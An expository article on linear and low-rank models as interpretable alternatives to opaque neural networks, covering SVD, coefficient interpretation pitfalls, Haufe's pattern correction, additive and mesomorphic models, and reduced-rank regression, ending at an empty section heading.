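# Linear and low-rank models as interpretable alternatives to opaque learned models

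## Linear and low-rank models, and what it means to understand a model

A linear model predicts a quantity by multiplying each input by a fixed number, then adding the products and a constant. Statisticians have fitted such models since the early nineteenth century, and they remain standard in medicine, economics and credit scoring. A low-rank model accounts for every entry in a large table of numbers using a few patterns that all the rows and columns share. A person can inspect the numbers in either kind of model. Large neural networks, the systems behind current chatbots and image generators, also consist of numbers, but nobody can follow their computation by reading those numbers, so they are considered opaque. A model is interpretable if a person can see how it predicts by reading its parameters, the numbers that fitting determines. Researchers use linear and low-rank models both in place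 of opaque models and to describe what opaque models do.

Written out, a linear model with n inputs is

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are their weights (or coefficients) and b is the constant. A made-up model of monthly rent might be 300 plus 12 for each square metre plus 50 for a balcony. It puts a flat of 60 square metres with a balcony at 300 + 720 + 50 = 1,070, and one more square metre adds 12 whatever the rest of the flat is like.

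### The rank of a table

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Take this one:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |

In the table with rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9), every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). Multiplying the column (2, 1, 3) by the row (1, 2, 3) gives the whole table. The entry in the third row and second column, for example, is 3 × 2 = 6. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of such column-times-row products that add up to it, so this table has rank one. Each product is a factor, with one weight for each row and one for each column. The rank is also the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others, and counting columns gives the same answer (Roughgarden and Valiant, 2017, *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD) and Low-Rank Matrix Approximations*).

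Their lecture notes open with a puzzle that shows how strong an assumption low rank is. A table of five rows and three columns has seven entries filled in and eight missing. Without further information, the missing entries could be anything, but if all rows are multiples of each other, all eight can be worked out. For example, the middle column has an 8 in the second row and a 12 in the third, so the third row is one and a half times the second. The third row ends in 6, so the second must end in 4.

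Low rank also makes a table shorter to write down. A table of 1,000 rows and 500 columns has 500,000 entries. Five factors need 5 × (1,000 + 500) = 7,500 numbers, or 1.5 per cent as many.

### The singular value decomposition

Measured data almost never have low rank exactly. If the 9 in the small table becomes a 10, the rank rises to two, although the table has hardly changed. What an analyst wants is the low-rank table closest to the measured one, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies it. The SVD writes any matrix A as a sum

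A = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each u is a column with one weight per row of the table, each vᵀ is a row with one weight per column, and each s is a number, the singular value, that gives the size of the factor. The u's all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, meaning that if one multiplies any two of them entry by entry and adds up, the result is zero. The same goes for the v's. The singular values are never negative and run from largest to smallest. Every matrix has an SVD, and it is close to unique: the singular values are fixed, and so are the factors unless two singular values are equal, apart from the freedom to flip the signs of a u and its v together. The original small table has one non-zero singular value, 14, because (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3) each have length √14.

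The theorem that makes the SVD so useful comes from psychology. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, had in mind a table of test scores, with one row per test and one column per person, which psychologists hoped to explain by a few underlying abilities. They proved that no table of rank k is closer to the original in squared error (the sum of the squared differences over all entries) than the one made by keeping the k largest terms of the SVD. This error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. With the 9 changed to a 10, the small table has singular values of about 14.66 and 0.34, so the best rank-one table has a squared error of only 0.12. Putting the 9 back would also produce a rank-one table, but with a squared error of 1. The SVD achieves a smaller total by spreading small errors over all nine entries. The guarantee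 holds for a complete table in which every entry counts equally. With missing entries or unequal weights, there is in general no such formula, and programs have to search for a good answer.

How many factors a low-rank model can drop depends on how fast the singular values fall. *SVD* (Gardos, 2026) gives the example of a week of traffic on the Abilene computer network, with 1,008 ten-minute intervals as rows and 121 flows between sites as columns. The table has the full rank of 121, but all but the first four to six singular values are small. Twenty factors reproduce the table with a relative error of 9 per cent, using 22,580 numbers instead of 121,968.

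A compact description need not be meaningful, though. Higham (2015), in *The singular value decomposition*, compresses a 1,067 by 1,600 pixel photograph of a blackboard to rank 40, which takes about 6 per cent as many numbers as the original. But each of the 40 factors is a plaid pattern of light and dark across the blackboard, and one would not find a factor that stands for a written word.

Principal component analysis, probably the most common use of the SVD, applies it to a table whose rows are cases and whose columns are measurements. The analyst first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that the factors describe differences between cases instead of the overall average. The v's are the principal components. The first is the direction in which the cases vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those before it. *Principal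 component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) describes the method as creating "new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance".

Such components may not correspond to anything real. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, draw three sets of points with identical principal components: a single round-edged cloud, several overlapping clouds, and a line that traces a dinosaur. They also discuss neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn's finding that smooth signals shifted in time produce wave-shaped components even when nothing oscillates. Eckart and Young had already asked when a component can be interpreted as an ability. Their answer, which is still a good one, was to give the same tests to two groups of people and analyse the groups separately. If the same pattern across tests appears in both, the interpretation has some support.

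### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers that alternate linear and non-linear steps. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a curved or bent function, the nonlinearity, to each result. A common choice replaces every negative number with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the errors on example data. Without the nonlinearity, extra layers would add nothing, since multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by their product. The nonlinearity makes the effect of one input depend on the others. For example, if a unit outputs x₁ + x₂ − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise, raising x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves the output unchanged when x₂ is 0 but raises it by 1 when x₂ is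 1, so no single weight can describe the effect of x₁.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer of the network computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back to it. There are two kinds of layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of percentages over that token and the earlier ones, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in those proportions. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately, as described in the previous paragraph. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities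 for the next token.

A transformer contains many matrices, and anyone can compute the SVD of each. Each SVD describes one step exactly, but it doesn't show what thousands of these steps do together, with nonlinearities between them and attention weights that change with every text.

### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the word "interpretable" covers several properties, and that a model can have one without the others. He was objecting to the common assumption that linear models are obviously interpretable and neural networks obviously are not.

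One of them is that a person, given the inputs and the parameters, can work through every step of the prediction by hand in a reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability. The rent model meets this standard easily. What counts as a reasonable time is open to argument, and researchers have since tested how well volunteers can do it.

Decomposability instead requires each part of the model to have a meaning one can state. In the rent model, for example, the 12 is the price of a square metre. The inputs must also mean something, so a model built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, however simple its formula. Even when the inputs are meaningful, readers can read too much into a weight. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

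The remaining property, algorithmic transparency, concerns the fitting procedure. For a linear model, one can describe the error as a function of the weights and prove, under mild conditions, that fitting ends at a single best answer. Nobody can give such a guarantee for training deep networks. This is the only property on which Lipton grants linear models a clear advantage. Networks can even be more decomposable, because they usually take raw inputs such as words or pixels, while a linear model often needs elaborately engineered inputs to approach their accuracy.

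In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) starts instead with models that are easy to understand and asks what makes them so. He considers only whether a person can grasp how a fitted model's output responds to its inputs. For linear models, he finds four reasons why a person can. The graph is a flat surface, which one can draw when there are one or two inputs. Each weight gives the strength of one input. The inputs' contributions add, with no interactions. Finally, a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all points. Only linear models have this last property, but a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is still easy to grasp by following its branches. Räz concludes that there is more than one way to understand a model, but that one can say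 quite precisely what understanding consists of for any particular kind of model, whereas Lipton was more inclined to call the whole notion ill-defined.

Räz accepts the flu example but sets it aside because it concerns the relation between the model and the world and doesn't affect how well we understand the formula. The distinction is sound, but it helps little in practice, since most people who look up the weight on vaccination want to learn about vaccination itself.

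### A linear model with ten thousand inputs

Size alone can make a linear model lose most of its interpretability. Suppose a model has 10,000 inputs, each either 0 or 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A person who needs ten seconds to multiply and add each term would take almost 28 hours to compute one prediction. A computer takes a fraction of a second, and Räz at one point equates simulatability with this kind of efficient computation, but Lipton's test was whether a human could do it. A summary doesn't help much either. If half the inputs are 1, the prediction is a constant plus 5,000 small terms. With the signs mixed at random, those terms typically add up to about 0.7 in either direction, and any ten of them can contribute at most 0.1, so no short list of inputs can explain the prediction.

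A linear model with 10,000 inputs still adds up their contributions, and each input still has the same effect everywhere. Each weight also has a meaning that can be stated, provided its input does, but nobody can keep 10,000 meanings in mind. With fewer than 10,000 examples to fit, many different sets of weights fit equally well, so there is no single best answer unless the analyst adds a rule for choosing among them. Räz accounts for this by treating understanding as a matter of degree, which declines as inputs are added and may eventually be lost. Lipton goes further and concludes that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large enough linear model.

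One can shrink the model by forcing most weights to zero or by replacing the 10,000 inputs with a handful of factors. A model with five factors has only five weights, but each factor is a weighted sum of up to 10,000 inputs, so a reader can't interpret the five weights until someone has worked out what the factors are.

### Replacing an opaque model and explaining one

When a linear model makes the decisions itself, its weights fully and exactly describe how it makes them. Lipton notes that FICO, which produces credit scores, trains its credit models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression is a linear model that uses a fixed curve to turn its output into a probability. Such a model may be wrong about who repays, but its weights still show exactly how it arrived at a score. Räz cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that in many cases such a model predicts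 no less well than an opaque one, contrary to the usual worry.

A stand-in model is a simple model fitted to imitate a trained network, as a way to study that network. Its weights describe the stand-in exactly, but whether they also describe the network depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the two models' outputs match. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since copying the network's mistakes makes a stand-in more faithful. One popular method fits a separate small linear model around each prediction. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* casts doubt on this method because one can compute the local slope of most networks directly, and it is unclear what the fitted model provides beyond a noisy estimate of that slope.

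The region over which one fits the stand-in also matters. Suppose a network has learned to output the square of its single input. The best straight line has a slope of 2 near 1 and −2 near −1. If one fits the line evenly over the whole range from −1 to 1, it is flat, and its weight of zero could mislead a reader into concluding that the network's output does not depend on its input.

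## Fitting a linear model and reading its coefficients

To fit a linear model, an analyst prepares the inputs, chooses a measure of error, usually adds a penalty on large weights and sets its strength, and then reads the coefficients. A computer can do the arithmetic for most tables in less than a second, but making the choices takes longer. Many of these choices change the coefficients a good deal while hardly changing the predictions.

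### Inputs and error

The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* uses the Python library to fit a linear model to the wages of 534 American workers surveyed in 1985. The inputs include age, years of education, years of experience, occupation and union membership. A categorical input such as occupation becomes a set of columns of zeros and ones, with one column per occupation. In each row these columns add up to 1, so one column is redundant, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same predictions unless the analyst drops that column or adds a penalty. Wages have a long upper tail, so the model predicts their base-10 logarithm.

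Numerical inputs usually need standardising, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This matters when the model is fitted with a penalty on its weights, because a length in millimetres has a weight a thousand times smaller than the same length in metres and would hardly be penalised. Without a penalty, standardising doesn't change the predictions.

For a numerical outcome, the usual choice is least squares:

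minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)²

Here i indexes the cases and j indexes the inputs. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. If C is the table of covariances between the inputs, and c lists the covariance of each input with the outcome, the best weights w satisfy Cw = c.

For a yes-or-no outcome, coded 1 or 0, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability and penalises confident mistakes heavily:

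pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ))

minimise −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

In logistic regression, a unit increase in an input multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by e^w, where w is the input's weight. A weight of 0.7 therefore roughly doubles the odds, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 67 per cent, but a probability of 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. If some weighted sum of the inputs separates the two outcomes perfectly, the weights grow without limit during fitting, and the simplest way to prevent this is to add a penalty on large weights.

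### Ridge, lasso and the strength of the penalty

With many inputs and few cases, least squares fits the noise along with the signal. Ridge regression and the lasso both accept a slightly worse fit in return for smaller weights:

ridge: minimise ½ (mean squared error) + ½ λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

lasso: minimise ½ (mean squared error) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which doesn't apply to the constant b. Suppose the model has one standardised input and λ is 0.2. Ridge divides the least-squares weight by 1.2, so 0.5 becomes 0.42 and 0.1 becomes 0.08. The lasso moves the weight towards zero by 0.2, stopping if it reaches zero, so 0.5 becomes 0.3 and 0.1 becomes exactly 0. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave these exact zeros as the reason the method "gives interpretable models".

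The lasso is the natural choice if only a few inputs matter, or if somebody has to read the model. It also shrinks the large weights, and analysts often undo that by refitting the remaining inputs without a penalty. Ridge suits problems where many inputs each contribute a little. When inputs are correlated, ridge pulls their coefficients towards each other, whereas the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, as *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* explains. Which one it keeps can depend on a handful of cases, so a zero from the lasso is poor evidence that an input is irrelevant. Zou says in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that the lasso may do badly when inputs are highly correlated or when there are far more inputs than cases. The elastic net uses both penalties, so it drops some inputs but tends to keep correlated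 ones together.

The analyst chooses λ by cross-validation, which involves splitting the cases at random into, say, ten groups, fitting the model on nine, measuring the error on the tenth, and repeating this until each group has served once as the test. After doing this for a range of λ values, the analyst can take the one with the lowest average error, as *A simulation-based comparison of Boruta, LASSO, and Elastic Net for variable selection* does, or, for a shorter model, the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. Both choices are based only on prediction error, and two models with equal errors may have very different coefficients.

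### What a coefficient means

A coefficient is the change in the prediction when its input rises by one unit and every other input stays fixed. In the wage model, education has a coefficient of 0.0547. Since the model predicts the logarithm of the wage, one more year of education multiplies the predicted wage by 10^0.0547, which is a rise of 13 per cent. (The tutorial itself reads the figure as 0.0547 dollars an hour. This is a slip, and an easy one to make once the outcome has been through a logarithm.)

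The size of a coefficient depends on the scale of its input, so it does not measure importance. The largest coefficient in magnitude in the wage model, −0.117, is for not being a union member, but that input is either 0 or 1, while age ranges over decades. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input puts them on a common scale. The coefficient for non-membership then drops to about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.43 for experience, 0.36 for age and 0.14 for education.

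A coefficient can have the opposite sign from the plain correlation. Age has a negative coefficient here, although older workers in the data earn more. The correlation compares older and younger workers without adjusting for their other differences, whereas the coefficient compares workers of different ages who match on every other variable in the model.

Interpreting a coefficient as a causal effect requires evidence from outside the model. For example, education may partly stand in for unmeasured aptitude. If so, according to the scikit-learn documentation, education's coefficient would overstate what a government could achieve by subsidising degrees.

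### Correlated inputs

The data also hardly constrain the negative coefficient for age. In the rows that the tutorial prints, age equals education plus experience plus six, and the averages over all 534 workers fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year. Survey analysts evidently computed experience from age and education, so almost no two workers with the same education and experience differ in age.

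Subtracting 0.031 from the coefficients of education and experience, adding 0.031 to that of age, and adjusting the constant gives the same prediction for nearly every worker. The coefficient of age is then zero. The coefficient of experience falls from 0.035 to 0.004, which lowers its scaled importance from 0.43 to about 0.05, and the 13 per cent for a year of education falls to less than 6 per cent. The tutorial's ranking of age and experience among the three most influential inputs therefore comes mostly from two large coefficients that cancel.

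The tutorial shows the problem by fitting the model 25 times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the workers, and plotting the coefficients. In some fits the coefficient of age is negative and that of experience is positive, and in others the signs are reversed. After dropping age, the coefficient of experience varies much less. For two inputs with correlation r, the variance of each least-squares coefficient is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. At r = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so the standard errors are about seven times as large.

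Dropping an input also changes what the remaining coefficients mean. Without age in the model, the education coefficient compares workers with equal experience, and those with more schooling are usually older.

### Suppressors and Haufe's correction

A stable coefficient can still be misleading. Suppose a signal s and a disturbance d are independent, each with variance 1. One sensor records x₁ = s + d, another records only the disturbance, x₂ = d, and the task is to predict s. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. The second input is uncorrelated with the target, yet its weight is as large as the first one's. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. The best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding x₂ reduces the error to zero.

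Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned about this in brain research, where the disturbance might be a heartbeat and a surgeon might consult a map of weights before operating. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the optimal model gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the second carries no information about the class.

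Their remedy is to ask the reverse question. The weights say how to compute the output from the inputs. The pattern says how strongly the output shows up in each input, and one obtains it by regressing every input on the model's output. For a single output ŷ the formula is

a = Cw / var(ŷ)

where C is again the covariance table of the inputs. For several outputs, the weights become the columns of a matrix W, and the pattern matrix is A = CWS⁻¹, where S is the covariance table of the outputs. In the example, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), because x₁ has variance 2 and shares the disturbance with x₂. Then

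Cw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0)

and the variance of the output is 1, so the pattern is (1, 0). It shows correctly that only the first sensor picks up the signal.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a disturbance overlapped with the signal and was six times as strong. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties raised this to 0.65 for the lasso and 0.76 for ridge, while the corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the weight maps had a patch of large weights where there was no signal. The patch was stable from one dataset to the next and would have passed a significance test, so resampling would not have shown that it was spurious.

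Penalizing the weights does not solve the problem, because small or sparse weights do not imply a small or sparse pattern. In the two-sensor example, ridge regression with λ = 0.1 changes the weights to about (0.84, −0.76), which are no easier to interpret. It also leaves a little of the disturbance in the output. Because the correction depends on the accuracy of that output, the corrected pattern then gives x₂ about 8 per cent of the value for x₁ instead of zero.

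For unpenalised least squares, the weights satisfy Cw = c, where c contains the covariance of each input with the target. The pattern is therefore proportional to c, which can be computed without fitting a model. In the simulation, these covariances did as well as the corrected patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses only the absolute values of its patterns, because the signs can depend on how the classes are coded and on the penalty.

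*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. In its medical example, the normal level of a disease marker differs between the sexes. Even if sex is unrelated to the disease, a model diagnoses the disease better when it subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex. The paper's conclusion seems too strong. "Marker minus the baseline for that sex" is a clear formula, and the mistake is to read each weight separately as a sign of association with the disease. The weights are still useful for deciding which sensor to unplug, since removing x₂ would ruin the prediction, but finding the source of the signal requires the pattern.

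Linear models fitted to a network's behaviour around a single case have the same problem. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) apply the correction to these local models by regressing the inputs of nearby training cases on the local model's output. In a test where the class depended on the product of two signals and a third input carried only the disturbance, three standard explanation methods gave the third input substantial importance, while the corrected version gave it almost none.

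### One curve per input

If the outcome rises with an input and then falls again, no single weight can describe it. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

y = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The curves may be smooth splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined end to end, or small neural networks with one input each, as in neural additive models. A reader can plot every curve and look up how much an input contributes at any value, but no longer has a single number per input. Only the height of a curve is arbitrary, since one can raise f₁ by 5 and lower b by 5 without changing the predictions, so programs make each curve average zero. The same warnings apply as for coefficients. When inputs are correlated, changes in one curve can offset changes in another, and in the two-sensor example the additive model would fit a falling line for x₂.

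An explainable boosting machine builds a curve for each input out of small decision trees. It takes the inputs in turn, fits a shallow tree on that input alone to the remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the input's curve. After thousands of rounds, each curve is made of steps, which can follow sudden jumps that a spline would smooth over. The program then looks for pairs of inputs whose joint effect would reduce the error further and adds a two-way table for each pair, which can be viewed as a heat map.

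Adding pair tables again requires a convention for dividing credit, this time between the tables and the single-input curves. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both average 10. Their product can be shown as a single table, or it can be rewritten around those averages as x₁x₂ = 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 100 + (x₁ − 10)(x₂ − 10) and shown as two rising lines, a constant and a table of the remainder. A person can read a few dozen curves and a few tables, but 100 inputs have 4,950 possible pair tables, which is too many to read.

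### Coefficients that change from case to case

Interpretable mesomorphic networks take a different route. They keep the form of a linear model but let a neural network choose the weights afresh for each case:

y = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + … + wₙ(x)xₙ

A mesomorphic neural network produces a separate short list of weights for each prediction, but the training data constrain only the weighted sum. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) show in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* that the weights can therefore be wrong even when the prediction is right. Suppose the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 the outcome is 14, which the network can produce with the correct weights, 1 and 3, or with 7 and 0. Hammer and colleagues argue that the lasso penalty in the original design makes this problem worse. The penalty is larger for 7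 and 0 than for 1 and 3, but it would favour 0 and 3.5, which also give 14 and are just as wrong.

In an experiment with the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise, the original network predicted almost as well as the noise allowed. In one case, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009. Nearly all of its prediction came from the constant w₀, so a reader would have concluded that neither input mattered.

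To fix this, Hammer and colleagues generate artificial points between each training case and similar ones, and penalise the network when the weights for that case poorly predict the network's output at those points. In the example, this changed the weights to 0.66 and 0.91 and left the test error almost unchanged. The weights can then be interpreted as the approximate slope of the network near the case, though the analyst has to check on fresh data that the penalty was strong enough.

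NIMO, which Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, restricts the network instead. With standardised inputs, the model is

y = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ (1 + gⱼ(all inputs except xⱼ))

where a neural network computes each gⱼ and the design forces gⱼ to be zero when all its inputs are at their means. Holding the other inputs at their means therefore leaves a straight line in xⱼ with slope βⱼ. And since gⱼ cannot depend on xⱼ, the network cannot produce the weight of 7 above, which requires dividing by x₁. In training, a formula gives the best β for the current network, so gradient descent only has to adjust the network.

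The βⱼ are thus as readable as ordinary coefficients, but they describe an average case that may not resemble many real ones. In a test function of Xu and colleagues,

y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁))

NIMO correctly recovered β₁ = 3, but when x₁ is zero, the true slope in x₁ is about 9 at x₂ = 0.5 and about −3 at x₂ = −0.5. The adjusted coefficients, β₁(1 + g₁), are 6 and 0 in these cases. They omit part of the slope because x₁ also affects the correction to x₂, so finding the effect of x₁ in a single case requires computing the full slope.

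Products of inputs also create ambiguity. For y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, NIMO can assign the product to the correction for x₁, to the correction for x₂, or to both in any proportion, without changing the predictions or the β's. Correlated inputs also make the model harder to interpret. On a dataset of Boston house prices, NIMO ranked access to radial highways as the most important of 13 inputs, while the lasso ranked it fourth. Xu and colleagues attribute such differences partly to correlated inputs, because each method may select a different input from the same correlated group.

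The restriction that protects the β's also prevents NIMO from learning a curve in a single input, such as x². Adding x² as an input lets the model fit such data well. But x and x² cannot vary separately, so the coefficient of x no longer describes a change that could occur with the other inputs held fixed.

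## Predicting many outcomes from a few shared factors

Analysts often predict many outcomes from the same inputs, for example 50 blood measurements from 100 facts about each patient. Separate linear models for the 50 outcomes need 5,000 coefficients, too many to read and, with only a few hundred patients, too many to estimate well. Fitting all the outcomes together by least squares gives the same coefficients. Reduced-rank regression assumes that the inputs affect the outcomes through a few shared factors. Each factor is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the prediction for each outcome is a weighted sum of the factors.

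Let Y be the table of outcomes and X the table of inputs, both with one row per case and both centred. The coefficient matrix B has one row per input and one column per outcome. The problem is to

minimise ‖Y − XB‖² subject to rank(B) ≤ r

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries. With p inputs and q outcomes, a matrix of rank r has r(p + q − r) free numbers. For 100 inputs, 50 outcomes and rank 3, that is 3 × 147 = 441 instead of 5,000. (Writing out the factors takes 450 numbers, but nine are redundant because one can mix the factors with each other without changing B.)

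T. W. Anderson worked out how to estimate such a matrix in *Estimating Linear Restrictions on Regression Coefficients for Multivariate Normal Distributions* (1951). Alan Izenman named the method in *Reduced-Rank Regression for the Multivariate Linear Model* (1975).

### The solution in three steps

Most low-rank problems with a complicated error measure require a search, but this one has a formula. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, explain it in a tutorial for neuroscientists:

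1. Fit ordinary least squares, which gives the coefficients B̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY and the fitted values Ŷ = XB̂.
2. Take the SVD of Ŷ and place its first r right singular vectors (the v's) side by side in a matrix Vᵣ, which has one row per outcome.
3. Project the coefficients onto these vectors: Bᵣ = B̂VᵣVᵣᵀ.

The columns of B̂Vᵣ are the weights of the inputs in each factor, and Vᵣ holds the weights of the factors in each outcome.

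To see why this works, note that the least-squares residuals Y − Ŷ are perpendicular to every weighted sum of the inputs. The columns of Ŷ and XB are all such sums, so the squares add up as in Pythagoras's theorem:

‖Y − XB‖² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖² + ‖Ŷ − XB‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on B, so we need to make XB as close as possible to Ŷ. XB has rank at most r, so by the Eckart–Young theorem it can't be closer to Ŷ than the sum of the first r terms of Ŷ's SVD. That sum is ŶVᵣVᵣᵀ, which equals XB̂VᵣVᵣᵀ, the predictions of Bᵣ.

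Suppose two uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1, and least squares predicts the first outcome as 3x₁ and the second as x₂. The coefficient matrix is diag(3, 1), the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. The fitted values have variances of 9 and 1, so the first right singular vector is (1, 0), and the rank-one solution is diag(3, 0). This solution keeps 90 per cent of the explained variance, but it predicts the same value of the second outcome for every case.

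Taking the SVD of the coefficients instead of the fitted values gives the same answer in this example only because the inputs have equal variances. If x₂ had a variance of 16, it would account for 16 of the 25 units of explained variance, and reduced-rank regression would keep diag(0, 1). The SVD of the coefficients would still keep the coefficient of 3, which would account for only 36 per cent of the explained variance.

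Reduced-rank regression also depends on the units of the outcomes. In separate regressions, recording an outcome in grams instead of kilograms only multiplies its coefficients by 1,000. In reduced-rank regression, the variance of that outcome's fitted values grows by a factor of a million, so the first factor is fitted almost entirely to that outcome. Analysts therefore usually standardise the outcomes. Anderson's version also uses the covariance of the least-squares residuals to give noisy outcomes less weight.

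When cases are scarce, it helps to add a ridge penalty, λ‖B‖², to the squared error. In their main text, Wu and Pillow recommend the same three steps with B̂ now holding the ridge coefficients, but this doesn't quite minimize the penalized error. The correct formula, which they derive in an appendix, is equivalent to stacking √λB̂ underneath the fitted values before taking the SVD.

For each factor, a reader now has 100 input weights and 50 outcome weights to interpret. The outcome weights are usually easier to start with because they show which outcomes move together. The input weights can mislead in the same ways as ordinary coefficients.

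### Principal component regression and partial least squares

Principal component regression also predicts from a few weighted sums of the inputs, but those sums are chosen without using the outcomes. The analyst computes the principal components of the inputs, keeps the first few and regresses the outcomes on those. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 100 and 1, and all the outcomes depend only on the second. The first principal component is the first input, so a model with one component explains none of the variation in the outcomes. Reduced-rank regression with one factor uses the second input, because only that input contributes to the fitted values.

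Standardising the inputs would fix this example but not the general problem. If 100 standardised inputs mostly rise and fall together, their common movement is the first component even if it is unrelated to the outcomes. But components chosen without the outcomes can't overfit them, so principal component regression can do better when there are few cases and the main components happen to predict the outcomes.

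Partial least squares finds the weighted sum of the inputs X and the weighted sum of the outcomes Y that have the largest possible covariance, with each set of weights scaled to length one. These weights are the first pair of singular vectors of XᵀY. The method then removes the input sum's contribution from X and repeats the search. It works even with more inputs than cases because it never has to invert XᵀX.

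But covariance grows with the spread of the inputs as well as with their correlation with the outcomes. Suppose that in the example there are 100 cases and a single outcome equal to the second input. The second input's covariance with the outcome is 1. The first input's true covariance with the outcome is 0, but in a sample of this size it will typically be about 1 or −1, because the first input's standard deviation is ten times as large. The first component then gives the two inputs weights of similar size, so it consists mostly of the irrelevant input, which varies more.

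### Choosing the rank

Cross-validation can choose the rank in the same way as it chooses the strength of a penalty, with ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on as the candidates. If the model also has a ridge penalty, the candidates are combinations of rank and λ. Measurements taken moments apart should go in the same group, since otherwise the test cases are near-copies of the training cases. The one-standard-error rule picks the smallest rank whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. According to Wu and Pillow, this choice also varies less between random splits of the data than the rank with the lowest error does.

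Information criteria avoid the repeated fitting by charging for each parameter. With n cases and equal, independent noise in the q outcomes, one picks the rank that minimises

nq log(‖Y − XBᵣ‖² / nq) + c · r(p + q − r)

where c is 2 for the Akaike criterion (AIC) and log n for the Bayesian one (BIC). In the model with 100 inputs and 50 outcomes, a fourth factor adds 143 parameters. With 1,000 cases, AIC accepts it if it lowers the squared error by about 0.6 per cent, while BIC requires about 2 per cent.

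The parameter count understates how well a factor can fit noise, because the SVD picks whichever direction happens to fit best. If the fourth factor is pure noise, it will typically reduce the squared error by about 265 times the noise variance, whereas 143 ordinary coefficients would reduce it by 143 times. On the same scale, AIC's penalty for the factor is 286, so AIC rejects it only narrowly. BIC's penalty is almost 1,000, so BIC is more likely to miss a factor that is real but weak.

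If the rank is too low, the model often predicts a few outcomes much worse on new cases than separate models would, like the second outcome in the diag(3, 1) example. The average error over all outcomes can still look fine, so it helps to check each outcome separately. As the rank grows too high, the error on new cases rises while the training error keeps falling, and the last factors change a lot between training groups.

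Even a well-chosen rank gives little information about how much each factor contributes. Wu and Pillow suggest also reporting the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λ's are now the variances of the predictions along each factor. The ratio equals the rank if all factors contribute equally and approaches 1 if a single factor dominates. For the full diag(3, 1) model, which has rank 2, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2.

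### Communication between two visual areas

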